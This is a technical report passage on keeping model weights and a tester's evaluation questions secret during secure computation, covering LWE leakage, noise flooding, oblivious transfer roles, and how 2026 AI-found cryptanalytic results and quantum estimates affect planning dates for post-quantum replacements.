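The encryption generally relies on LWE or its compact ring version. Consider a simplified scheme with one secret number, in which all arithmetic keeps only the last four digits. The tester's secret key is 1234. To encrypt 5, the tester picks a random number, 4321, multiplies it by the key (which leaves 2114), adds the message times 100, and adds a little noise, here 2. The ciphertext is the pair (4321, 2616). To decrypt, the tester subtracts 4321 × 1234 from 2616, gets 502, and rounds to 500, which encodes the message 5.

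The developer holds (4321, 2616) and every other ciphertext the tester sent. Each one is a noisy equation in the unknown key. With one unknown, anyone could try all ten thousand keys, but real keys have hundreds or thousands of unknowns, and the usual methods for solving equations fail because of the noise. If somebody finds a way to solve them, the developer can recover the key and read everything the tester ever encrypted under it, even if the tester has deleted the key. While the developer keeps the ciphertexts, the tester's questions are safe only as long as LWE remains hard to solve.

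The reply to the tester depends on the developer's weights, and it can expose them much sooner. The developer multiplies both numbers of the ciphertext by its weight, 7, and gets (247, 8312). It subtracts its random mask, 15 × 100, and sends back (247, 6812). The tester decrypts this to 2014, which means 20 with noise 14. The 20 reveals nothing because the mask was random. But the tester knows its original noise was 2, so it can divide 14 by 2 to get the weight immediately, without breaking the encryption. It could also find the weight from the first number, because 7 × 4321 leaves a remainder of 247.

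The developer can fix this by adding an encryption of zero with fresh randomness and a lot of extra noise, a technique called noise flooding. If the developer draws the extra noise evenly from N values, the statistical distance between a result with hidden noise 14 and a result with none is 14/N. To reduce this distance to 2⁻⁴⁰, the range has to be about 2⁴⁰ times as wide as the noise it covers, so real schemes need much larger numbers than this example. The distances also add up across results. A million results at 2⁻⁴⁰ each give a total of up to about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million, so protecting many results takes an even wider range.

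The extra noise hides the 14, and the fresh randomness has to hide the 247. In the fast ring-based schemes, an ordinary new encryption of zero looks random only while ring-LWE holds, so a tester that kept the results might recover the weights later. One remedy is for the tester to send many encryptions of zero in advance and for the developer to add up a random selection of them. If there are enough to choose from, the first number of the sum is almost exactly uniform, whatever the tester's computing power. The developer's weights are then statistically secure in this part of the protocol, though the tester's questions are not.

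The nonlinear steps can still expose the weights. At each comparison, both parties hold shares of an intermediate value. If the tester is the extension sender, it can recover the developer's shares by computing one discrete logarithm. Combining them with its own shares gives it the inputs and outputs of each layer, from which it can solve for the weights. A developer that wants its weights to stay secret should therefore insist on being the extension sender in every comparison. A failure of LWE or of the discrete logarithm would then expose the tester's questions, but recovering the weights would still take a 128-bit search.

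If the questions need longer protection than the weights, the parties can swap all their roles. The developer encrypts its weights, the tester computes on them with its questions and floods the results with noise, and the tester is the extension sender in the comparisons.

### Secrets, roles and assumptions

The table assumes that every protocol that needs base OTs uses Chou and Orlandi's.

| Protocol | Role | Secret | Rests on | What a break exposes |
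| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffie-Hellman OT | Sender | Unchosen messages | Discrete logarithm | Every message in the batch |
| Diffie-Hellman OT | Receiver | Choices | Nothing (perfect) | – |
| OT extension | Sender | Unchosen messages | 128-bit search, hash function | Every message |
| OT extension | Receiver | Choices | Discrete logarithm, generator | Every choice |
| Garbled circuit with OT extension | Garbler | Its input | 128-bit search for the offset | Its whole input |
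| Garbled circuit with OT extension | Circuit evaluator | Its input | Discrete logarithm, generator | Its whole input |
| Garbled circuit without extension | Garbler | Its input | Discrete logarithm, 128-bit search | Its whole input |
| Garbled circuit without extension | Circuit evaluator | Its input | Nothing (perfect) | – |
| GMW with OT extension | Extension sender | Its shares | 128-bit search, hash function | Inputs and intermediate values |
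| GMW with OT extension | Extension receiver | Its shares | Discrete logarithm, generator | Inputs and intermediate values |
| Homomorphic encryption | Party that encrypts | Its data | LWE or ring-LWE | Everything under that key |
| Homomorphic encryption | Party that computes | Its data (such as weights) | Nothing, with flooding and statistically random zeros | – |

### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to call a protocol post-quantum because its symmetric part is. In a garbled circuit with OT extension, AES and a hash function account for almost all the computation, and no known quantum attack breaks either at sufficient key lengths. The elliptic-curve messages are easy to overlook in a transcript of 199 terabytes, since by Chou and Orlandi's count 128 base OTs need only 32 × 129 = 4,128 bytes of curve points. Yet an attacker who recorded the transcript needs only the discrete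 logarithm of one of those points, the 32-byte A, to read the evaluator's input.

Replacing the base OT can also introduce a weakness if the designer checks the security of only one party. *Efficient and Tight Oblivious Transfer from PKE with Tight Multi-User Security* (Badrinarayanan, Masny and Mukherjee, 2021) builds an OT from encryption whose public keys look random, and many post-quantum OTs work in a similar way. The receiver's choice then stays secret only while nobody can tell a real public key from a random string. With correlated OT, that choice is the garbler's offset, which Chou and Orlandi's protocol hid perfectly. The new base OT protects the evaluator better against quantum computers, but it gives the evaluator a second way to attack the garbler.

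Another error is to judge a protocol only by its online phase, the part that runs once the parties know their inputs. Many systems do their OTs beforehand on random bits. The University of Toronto's *Lecture 10* notes show how a receiver that holds a random choice r and the matching random message can then use its real choice b by sending a correction bit, b ⊕ r. This step is secure against unlimited computing power if r stays secret. But if the parties produced r with a computational OT, a recorder that kept the earlier messages can recover r and then compute b from the correction bit. The same applies to Heath's version of GMW, in which the parties prepare shared random bits by OT and later reveal each input bit XORed with one of them. The designer has to trace the preparation messages as carefully as the online ones, and assume that the recorder kept both.

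## Judging when the underlying assumptions could fail

The designer now has a list of messages and the mathematical problem that protects each one, and needs to estimate how long each problem will stay hard. This became much more difficult in the second half of 2026, because AI models began to find new attacks on cryptography and the models' developers have not published all of these attacks.

### Elliptic curves on ordinary computers

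Chou and Orlandi's OT relies on the discrete logarithm being hard to compute, usually on an elliptic curve with about 2²⁵⁶ points. The standard attack on an ordinary computer is John Pollard's rho method of 1978. The attacker multiplies random powers of the public numbers g and A until two different combinations give the same result. In the small example with g = 2, A = 8 and remainders after division by 23, 2⁵ and 2² × 8 both leave 9. Since 8 is 2ᵃ, 5 = 2 + a, so a = 3. Finding a match usually takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of points, which is 2¹²⁸ for a 256-bit curve.

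In October 2026 researchers found a method that is faster in theory. It grew out of work on 3-SAT, the puzzle of setting n true-or-false variables so that a long list of three-part conditions all hold. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that the hardest cases take time 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI published a refutation on 26 October, with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic published its own within six hours, according to a chronology by Satoru Kanno (菅野), chief technology officer of the Japanese company GMO Connect. By the end of the month, Akshima, Kiltz and colleagues in Bochum had used OpenAI's technique to compute discrete logarithms on a b-bit curve. Root.cz, a Czech technology site, gives the expected running time as

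2^(O(b / (log b)^¼))

At practical sizes, the constant C hidden by the O matters more than anything else in the formula. If we ignore smaller terms and use base-2 logarithms, the running time at 256 bits is about 2^(152C), so the method is faster than Pollard's only if C is below 0.84. With C = 1, it would become faster at around 65,000 bits.

Root.cz notes that the papers give no concrete figure for the computation needed to attack P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve. Kanno worked through a later version by Liu, Zhang and Ren of Zhejiang University and found that one step, a search through combinations, would take far more computation at P-256 than Pollard's whole attack. He sees no reason yet to lower the estimate of 128 bits, but he does not rule out a faster way to do that step.

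Larger curves would be a weak defense if the constant C fell. With C = 0.5, a 256-bit curve would have 76 bits of security instead of 128, and a 384-bit curve would have 112 instead of 192.

### The undisclosed discovery

On 2 December 2026, the NSA told operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. But in a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA wrote that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

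A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the lattice results Anthropic had published two days earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, attributes the unpublished findings to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a report that British officials had confirmed an undisclosed discovery and also saw no immediate threat. Nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cloudflare, jointly endorsed the government's advice.

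None of the AI companies or agencies has published the method, the resources it needs or the name of the system it attacks, so anything more specific is inference. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. His evidence is that the NSA told operators to look for uses of elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but did not list RSA, and that it accepts P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA as stopgaps. He thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the news came from AI companies and the agencies mentioned no progress in quantum hardware.

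The NSA's list may not mean that the algorithms on it are broken. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the NSA never called them broken, and that none of them had approval for national security systems anyway. But this doesn't explain why browser makers, who don't have to follow the list, then began moving away from P-256. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (Google, 2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that sign with P-256 keys. Mozilla also announced a move away from P-256. Three months is very short notice for the web.

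Other guesses rest on less evidence. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, whom Tsai also quotes, advised people to assume that the problem affects RSA as well as elliptic curves, although the NSA's stopgaps suggest otherwise. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the agency already knew of the weakness, because it dropped P-256 from its approved list in 2015 while accepting RSA of the same nominal strength. This evidence is circumstantial.

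Someone planning a protocol should treat 256-bit curves as already broken. If that assumption is wrong, the precaution takes very little work, because only the base oblivious transfers need replacing. If it is right, the US government and a rival state may not be equally well informed, since the US has received a briefing that the rival has not, and either may have found the attack by itself.

The certificate changes matter less for old recordings, because someone who can forge a certificate can impersonate a website from then on but can't use the forgery to decrypt traffic recorded earlier.

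### Elliptic curves and RSA on quantum computers

RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Secure computation uses RSA less than elliptic curves, although some older homomorphic encryption, such as the Paillier scheme, rests on a closely related problem. In 2020 a team factored an 829-bit number with the number field sieve, the best attack that runs on ordinary computers. The work took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core. NIST, the US standards agency, rates 2,048-bit RSA at 112 bits of security and 3,072-bit RSA at 128.

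Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm solves both factoring and discrete logarithms by finding how often a sequence repeats. To factor 15, for example, we can divide successive powers of 2 by 15 and keep the remainders, which are 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, 2 and so on, repeating every four steps. Raising 2 to half of four gives 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a 2,048-bit number the sequence is far too long to write out, but a quantum computer could find how often it repeats.

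Quantum bits, or qubits, make frequent errors, so a large computation needs many physical qubits to act together as each reliable one. Published estimates of the total have fallen quickly:

| Target | Estimate | Physical qubits | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RSA, 2,048 bits | Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| RSA, 2,048 bits | Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| 256-bit curve | Google, March 2026 | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
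| 256-bit curve | Caltech, Berkeley and Oratomic, March 2026 | About 26,000 atoms | A few days |

The 2019 and 2025 figures both assume that one operation in a thousand goes wrong and that each qubit interacts only with its neighbors, so the entire 20-fold reduction came from better algorithms and error correction. For elliptic curves, Craig Costello writes on ScienceAlert that Google reduced earlier estimates about ten-fold.

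Existing machines are much smaller. Costello cites a 120-qubit IBM chip from late 2025, which has about 1/4,000 of the qubits in Google's figure. Laboratories have controlled thousands of neutral atoms, but using 26,000 of them in an attack would also require running millions of nearly error-free operations on them for days, which is much harder than trapping them. IBM aims to build a fault-tolerant machine, one that corrects its own errors, by 2029.

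The March 2026 estimates changed some experts' minds. In *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, Valsorda explains that they made the switch to quantum-resistant systems seem more urgent to him than it had a few months earlier. A clear warning sign would be a machine that runs dozens of error-corrected qubits for hours, since the remaining work would then mostly be scaling up.

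### Structured lattices

ML-KEM, the US post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys, relies on a structured version of LWE. Each noisy equation in plain LWE has its own random coefficients, while ring-LWE derives the coefficients for a whole block of equations from one random row. With four unknowns, the row (3, 1, 4, 2) also gives (−2, 3, 1, 4), (−4, −2, 3, 1) and (−1, −4, −2, 3). Each row shifts the previous one a place to the right and flips the sign of the number that wraps around. This structure saves a lot of space and computing time, but it also gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

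The row length is the ring degree, n. Module-LWE arranges such blocks in a k by k grid, where k is the rank. ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and uses ranks of 2, 3 and 4 for its three security levels.

The best practical attacks treat the equations as a lattice, a regular arrangement of points in hundreds of dimensions, without using the pattern. They look for an unusually short step between two points by solving smaller problems, each in β dimensions. ML-KEM's designers estimated the work at 2^(0.292β) on ordinary computers and 2^(0.265β) on quantum computers. For the smallest version, ML-KEM-512, β is about 403, which gives roughly 2¹¹⁸ and 2¹⁰⁷, so a quantum computer helps much less here than it does against RSA.

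On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased Claude model, that does exploit the pattern. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers that had seen the results two weeks earlier, gives the running time in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) as

n^(poly(k) · log n)

Here poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. If the rank is fixed, the time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows only slightly faster than a polynomial in n. The previous best attacks take exponential time. Anthropic also published a version of the main claims in the proof checker Lean, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*.

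At the sizes in use, however, the new algorithm is far slower than the old attacks. CIRG estimates that breaking ML-KEM-512 this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The algorithm's advantage also comes from growing n, so it does not apply to ML-KEM, which gains security by raising k.

People who agree on these facts draw different conclusions. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) argues that ring-LWE and module-LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers and that constants often improve. NIST (2026) assessed the work and remains confident in its standards. CIRG expects better versions of the attack soon, but considers it an open question whether they will ever threaten practical sizes. Anthropic still ranks ML-KEM among the strongest public-key algorithms, but has less long-term confidence in structured lattices.

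In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, that it had found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the other NIST standards were unaffected, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Breaking a signature scheme exposes no recorded secrets, but HAWK also uses structured lattices, so the attack is a reason to expect more surprises.

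The other sign was an attack that runs on ordinary computers and builds on the refutation of ETH. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) lists ChatGPT as the author, "with a lot of prompting from Nigel Paul Smart", a well-known cryptographer. The attack works best when the secret consists of zeros and ones and the noise is very small. It takes time 2^(O(N/√(log N))), where N is the number of connections in the network of constraints that encodes the problem. The constants in the solver are extremely large, and the paper gives no practical size at which the attack would outperform others.

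### Why homomorphic encryption is more exposed

ML-KEM uses a small ring and a rank above one. Fast homomorphic encryption usually uses a rank of one and a ring degree in the thousands or tens of thousands, and Anthropic's algorithm gains most at those parameters. When the rank is fixed, the algorithm takes roughly 2^(c·(log₂ n)²) operations, where n is the ring degree and c is a constant.

| System | Ring degree n | Rank k | (log₂ n)² |
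| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ML-KEM-512 | 256 | 2 | 64 |
| Homomorphic encryption, moderate | 8,192 | 1 | 169 |
| Homomorphic encryption, large | 32,768 | 1 | 225 |
| Homomorphic encryption, very large | 65,536 | 1 | 256 |

From the first row to the last, n grows 256-fold but (log₂ n)² grows only fourfold. If nothing else changed, the exponent of an ordinary lattice attack would grow roughly in proportion to n, so the new algorithm should eventually become faster.

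Noise grows during a homomorphic computation, so designers leave room for it by using a much larger modulus, the number at which the arithmetic wraps around. ML-KEM's modulus is 3,329, which takes 12 bits. A widely used 2018 standard for homomorphic encryption allows up to 218 bits at ring degree 8,192 and 881 bits at degree 32,768. A larger modulus makes ordinary attacks easier, and the standard sets these limits so that the attacks still take about 2¹²⁸ operations at every degree. The larger modulus therefore uses up the extra security that a larger ring would otherwise provide.

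At degree 32,768, the new algorithm needs to beat only 2¹²⁸, which it would do if c were below 128/225, or about 0.57. CIRG's figure for ML-KEM-512 implies that c is above 1000/64, or about 15.6, at rank 2. c should be lower at rank 1, but CIRG gives no number for that case or for any homomorphic encryption setting. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), the security firm Trail of Bits explains that the modulus, the noise and the rank all strongly affect whether the attack works. Ryan considers ring degrees of 256, 512 and 1,024 safely too small for the attack to work.

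Nothing published suggests that anyone could break homomorphic encryption with this algorithm, even with a large quantum computer. But if the algorithm improved, the usual remedy of choosing a larger ring would not help much. Raising the degree from 32,768 to 65,536 at the same modulus roughly doubles the exponent of an ordinary attack but increases the new algorithm's exponent by only 14 percent. In CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic’s Lattice Papers*, Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, makes the related point that the efficient schemes BFV and CKKS are affected, while the GSW scheme, which can run on plain LWE, is not, but is very inefficient.

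### Plain LWE and LPN

The case for plain LWE's security grew stronger in 2026. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no improved quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no improved non-quantum attack on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. Other results in the same release strengthen the theory behind plain LWE, and CIRG calls this "meaningful evidence" for its security. Plain LWE also has an older theoretical advantage, Oded Regev's 2005 proof that anyone who can solve random instances of it can use a quantum computer to solve the hardest instances of certain lattice problems.

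The best attacks are the same block-by-block lattice searches as before, with the same formulas for their running time, so a designer can increase security by adding unknowns. Smart's paper also extends its method to plain LWE, again without a practical running time. A new attack that needs no pattern in the equations would greatly change the estimate and would also threaten structured lattices.

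Learning parity with noise (LPN) is the same kind of problem with single bits. Each equation is a sum of secret bits, and a small fraction of the answers are flipped. LPN is closely related to decoding error-correcting codes, and some newer forms of OT extension use it because it greatly reduces traffic. The basic attack, which Eugene Prange published in 1962, is to pick as many equations as there are unknowns, solve them as if none of the answers were flipped, and check the result.

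Suppose one answer in a hundred is wrong. With 1,000 unknowns, a random choice of 1,000 equations is free of errors about once in 23,000 tries, so the attack is easy. With 10,000 unknowns, it takes about 2¹⁴⁵ tries. A quantum computer could reduce that to about 2⁷² rounds, but each round would involve solving thousands of equations. The estimate depends heavily on the error rate and the number of unknowns. It also depends on the code, since fast protocols replace random equations with ones that are quicker to compute. In 2023, researchers found practical attacks on Silver, a very fast family of codes from 2021. A designer who relies on LPN should therefore choose a conservative code, even though it is slower.

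### AES and hash functions

For AES with a 128-bit key, no known attack using an ordinary computer is much faster than trying all 2¹²⁸ keys. Grover's 1996 quantum search algorithm needs only about 2⁶⁴ steps, but it has to do them one after another. At a million steps a second, which is optimistic for a quantum computer, that takes about 585,000 years. Splitting the search among more machines speeds it up only by the square root of their number, so finishing in ten years would take around 3.4 billion of them.

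Searching for a 256-bit key takes 2¹²⁸ quantum steps, the square root of the number of possible keys. The same square-root rule applies to the offset in a garbled circuit and to the 128-bit secret s in OT extension, which takes 2⁶⁴ quantum steps to find. For a hash function with 256-bit output, finding an input that matches a given hash takes about 2²⁵⁶ tries on an ordinary computer and 2¹²⁸ quantum steps.

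Refuting ETH does not change these figures much. An attacker can write the search for an AES key as a 3-SAT problem, but the usual circuit for AES-128 has 6,400 AND gates, so the problem has thousands of variables. Slightly reducing an exponent in the thousands still leaves an attack much slower than trying all 2¹²⁸ keys. The figures would change if someone found a weakness in the design of AES or a 3-SAT algorithm that is fast at practical sizes.

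| Assumption | Best published ordinary attack | Best published quantum attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256-bit curves | 2¹²⁸ steps (an unpublished attack may be faster) | Minutes, with under 500,000 qubits |
| RSA, 2,048 bits | About 2¹¹² | Under a week, with under 1 million qubits |
| ML-KEM-512 | About 2¹¹⁸ | About 2¹⁰⁷ |
| Ring-LWE in homomorphic encryption | About 2¹²⁸ at standard sizes | Somewhat below 2¹²⁸; no figure for Anthropic's algorithm |
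| Plain LWE | Depends on size | Slightly less than the ordinary attack |
| LPN | Depends on size, noise and code | About half the exponent |
| AES-128 | About 2¹²⁸ | About 2⁶⁴ steps in sequence |

### Forecasts and deadlines

Blanco-Romero and colleagues cite surveys that point to a code-breaking quantum computer between 2030 and 2040, but some experts now see a significant chance of one between 2029 and 2031, according to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption*.

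Governments have set dates for replacing vulnerable systems. After an executive order in June 2026, the White House budget director gave federal agencies their instructions in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026).

| Who | What | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US national security systems | All new purchases | 2027 |
| US national security systems | Everything | 2035 |
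| US agencies, high-value systems | Key exchange | End of 2030 |
| US agencies, high-value systems | Signatures | End of 2031 |
| US agencies, other systems | Everything | 2035 |
| United Kingdom | High-priority systems | 2031 |
| United Kingdom | Everything | 2035 |
| Australia | Move to post-quantum cryptography | 2030 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |

MeriTalk gives the federal dates, and Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives those for national security systems. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* gives the British dates, which did not change after Anthropic's result. Costello gives the Australian target, and Pogorelec (2026) gives Google's in *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline*.

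These dates show how fast officials think organizations can move, not when they expect a break. NIST's Dustin Moody told The Korea Times that past transitions took 10 to 15 years, so a 2035 deadline would look much the same whether officials feared a break in 2032 or in 2045. The order of the deadlines is more informative, because key exchange comes before signatures on the grounds that an attacker can record traffic now and break the key exchange later. NIST now plans to retire vulnerable algorithms sooner but has not given new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

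### Turning estimates into planning dates

Mosca's inequality needs a date for the break. It is easier to start from the other end:

1. Add the secret's lifetime to the date of the last run. This gives the date until which the protection must hold.
2. List every assumption whose failure alone would expose the secret.
3. For each assumption, ask whether the chance that it fails before that date is acceptably small. Include failures that somebody keeps quiet about.
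4. If it is not, change the protocol or take the secret out of it.

The answers below are for a last run in 2029, as in the earlier example, and for well-chosen key sizes. They are judgement calls based on the evidence above.

| Secret | Must hold until | Curves and RSA | Structured lattices | Plain LWE | AES-256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths or coding questions | 2031 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
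| Commercial value of weights | 2032 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training methods | 2039 | No | Only with a second assumption | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons questions and answers | 2054 | No | No | Doubtful | Probably |
| Key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction | 2104 | No | No | No | Doubtful |

RSA gets the same answer as curves because some experts expect quantum computers by 2031, although it may well outlast them on ordinary computers.

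A designer can make "acceptably small" more precise by setting a limit, such as a 5 percent chance of failure over the whole period. That limit allows a yearly chance of failure of about 1 in 100 for questions that must stay secret until 2031, and about 1 in 550 for weapons questions, which must stay secret until 2054.

### The objection that these dates are guesses

Probably no one can know that the yearly chance of a break is below 1 in 550, and a track record does not prove it. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates from experience alone, gives something that has lasted n years a chance of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) of lasting m more. By this rule, AES, which dates from 1998, has a 51 percent chance of surviving another 28 years, and ML-KEM, whose design dates from 2017, has a 26 percent chance of surviving the same period. Cryptographers have better reasons than age for trusting AES,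 since they understand why the known kinds of attack fail against it, but no one can convert that understanding into a probability.

The survey forecasts may also be about the wrong event, the arrival of a large quantum computer. If Valsorda is right, 256-bit curves failed in 2026 to a mathematical attack that runs on ordinary computers. AI also makes past rates of progress a poor guide. Aaronson describes decades of mathematical research happening in weeks, so an assumption that survived twenty years of human scrutiny may now face a comparable amount of work within a year or two.

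In most rows of the table, however, the guess doesn't affect the decision. Weapons questions need protection until 2054, so designers shouldn't rely on structured lattices for them, whether they expect the lattices to fail in 2035 or 2050. Curves are unsuitable for any of the secrets, even if the rumors about them are wrong, because a quantum computer able to break them could arrive before 2031.

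Guessing how long an assumption will hold matters most for training methods, which must stay secret until 2039. A designer unsure whether structured-lattice assumptions will hold that long can combine them with a second assumption, so that anyone who recorded the transcript has to break both. This adds little overhead for 128 base OTs but a great deal for homomorphic encryption of every test question.

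## Replacing the vulnerable steps with post-quantum ones

Garbled circuits and secret-sharing protocols use elliptic curves only for the base oblivious transfers (OTs), so a designer can remove the curves by replacing a few kilobytes of the transcript. Homomorphic encryption is harder to repair because the tester's questions are themselves encrypted with the lattice scheme, and switching to a safer lattice problem can slow the whole computation.

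### An OT from a key-encapsulation scheme

ML-KEM is a key-encapsulation scheme. One party generates a public key and a secret key. Another party uses the public key to produce a random shared secret and a ciphertext, and the owner of the secret key recovers the shared secret from the ciphertext. Masny and Rindal (2019), in *Endemic Oblivious Transfer*, showed how to build OT from several assumptions, among them LWE and the difficulty of decoding error-correcting codes. With a key-encapsulation scheme, their method works like this:

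1. The receiver generates a key pair. It then picks a random string as long as a public key and puts it in the slot of the message it does not want.
2. It hashes that string, subtracts the hash from its public key, and puts the result in the slot of the message it wants. It sends both slots.
3. To each slot, the sender adds the hash of the other slot. This gives it two public keys, and it produces a shared secret and a ciphertext for each.
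4. The sender masks each message with the matching shared secret and sends everything over. The receiver can recover only one of the two secrets.

For example, suppose keys are two-digit numbers and arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. The receiver wants message 1 and its public key is 37. It puts a random number, 82, in slot 0. If the hash of 82 is 15, it puts 37 − 15 = 22 in slot 1. The sender receives 82 and 22. For message 1, the sender computes 22 + 15 = 37, which is the receiver's key. If the hash of 22 is 61, the key for message 0 is 82 + 61 = 143, shortened to 43, and the receiver has no secret key for 43. The receiver cannot adjust slot 0 to make the key for message 0 one of its own, because any change to slot 0 also changes the hash used to compute the key for message 1.

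Unlike Chou and Orlandi's protocol, this one protects neither side permanently. An algorithm that solved the lattice problem behind ML-KEM would let the sender tell which of 43 and 37 is the genuine key, and would let the receiver decrypt the ciphertext made with 43. If these are the base transfers of a garbled circuit, solving that one problem would expose both the evaluator's input and the garbler's secret offset.

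*A Framework for Efficient and Composable Oblivious Transfer* (Peikert, Vaikuntanathan and Waters, 2008) uses a public random string in place of the hash. The string contains two random values, say 20 for message 0 and 64 for message 1. Working modulo 100, a receiver that wants message 1 and has the key 37 sends 37 − 64 = 73. The sender adds each public value to 73 and gets 93 for message 0 and 37 for message 1. The framework also works with Diffie-Hellman and factoring assumptions, and it can protect one side statistically, depending on how the string is set up.

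When two rival states share the string, whoever chooses it could build in a hidden trapdoor, use it to distinguish genuine keys from shifted ones, and then read every choice from the transcript. The states could avoid this by generating the string from a hash of a public text that neither controls.

### A gap in the proof against quantum cheats

Masny and Rindal's security proof must identify which message a cheating receiver is trying to obtain. It checks which of the two slots the receiver hashed first, since an honest receiver must hash the unwanted slot before it can fill in the other. A quantum computer can hash both slots in superposition in a single step, so neither comes first.

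*Natural Barriers to Quantum Extraction* (Bartusek and Januzelli, 2026) proves that no other proof of the same kind can work either, whichever key-encapsulation scheme the parties use. The paper describes a quantum receiver that runs the honest steps for both choices at once and settles on one only at the end. Half the time, the receiver runs a dummy version instead, which lets it detect any attempt to learn its choice early. The comparison with a trusted referee then fails because the referee would have to know the choice before the receiver has made one.

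The attack does not give the receiver both messages. Bartusek and Januzelli also proved that if someone then picks one of the sender's two masks at random and asks a quantum receiver for it, the receiver can produce it with probability at most ½ plus a negligible amount. They have no example yet of a larger protocol that fails because of the gap, and they leave open whether any practical method can turn a key-encapsulation scheme into a two-message OT with a full proof.

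The gap matters very little against an attacker who only records transcripts. The cheating receiver needs a quantum computer during the run, and a receiver that hashed its slots on an ordinary computer in 2027 cannot hash them in superposition later. The gap matters more to two states that plan to use one protocol well into the 2030s, because a larger proof that relies on the referee comparison for this OT no longer holds against a quantum participant.

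### Time and data for the base transfers

Patton and Schwabe (2025), in *Prepping for post-quantum*, report that a key exchange sends 2,272 bytes with ML-KEM-768 and 64 bytes with an elliptic curve. An OT built from ML-KEM-768 sends about twice as much as the ML-KEM-768 key exchange, because the receiver sends two strings as long as a public key and the sender returns two ciphertexts. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) lists sizes and speeds for all three levels of ML-KEM, and the table below uses them to calculate the data sent and computing time for a set of base OTs. Because the paper measured the operations separately, the times include one key generation, two encapsulations and one decapsulation per OT, but not hashing or network delay.

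| Scheme | Data per OT | 128 base OTs | 256 base OTs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ML-KEM-512 | 3,136 bytes | 0.40 MB, 3.9 ms | 0.80 MB, 7.8 ms |
| ML-KEM-768 | 4,544 bytes | 0.58 MB, 6.1 ms | 1.16 MB, 12.2 ms |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 6,272 bytes | 0.80 MB, 8.4 ms | 1.61 MB, 16.7 ms |

The results are similar for whole protocols. The README of *Saber OT*, an open-source implementation, reports 17.7 milliseconds for 128 OTs by Masny and Rindal's method with Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, and 12.9 milliseconds for Chou and Orlandi's protocol. Both figures are averages over 1,000 runs on a single machine. The difference of about 5 milliseconds is much smaller than the delay of one message between continents.

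The overhead is so low that there is no good reason to use structured lattices for the base OTs. FrodoKEM, a key-encapsulation scheme based on plain LWE, has keys and ciphertexts of about 21.5 kilobytes each at its highest security level. By the same method, 256 base OTs would take about 22 megabytes, roughly one ten-millionth of the 199-terabyte transcript in the Llama2-7B test.

Post-quantum OTs are still too slow to replace OT extension. At the ML-KEM-768 speeds, one processor core could handle about 21,000 OTs a second, while *A Survey on Quantum-Safe Cryptographic Mechanisms* (2026) estimates that large secure computations need millions to billions per second. A tester could still use post-quantum OTs for its input alone. The 7.7 million input bits of the Llama2-7B test would take about six minutes of computation and 35 gigabytes. But OTs based on ML-KEM would not hide the questions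 permanently, and permanent hiding was the reason for skipping OT extension.

### Key lengths for the symmetric parts

The rest of a garbled circuit needs no new mathematics. *Oblivious Transfer is in MiniQCrypt* (2020) restates Yao's result for quantum attackers: garbling stays secure as long as some function exists that is easy to compute and that a quantum computer cannot reverse. *Dispelling Myths on Superposition Attacks* (2020) includes a more exact theorem, which takes the OTs as ideal. A quantum garbler then learns nothing about the evaluator's input. A quantum evaluator gains an advantage of at most

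(2^(n_X + n_Y) − 1) · ε

where n_X and n_Y are the lengths of the two inputs in bits and ε is the most that an attacker can gain against the cipher. For a single gate with one bit from each side, the factor is 2² − 1 = 3, which matches the three rows that the evaluator cannot open.

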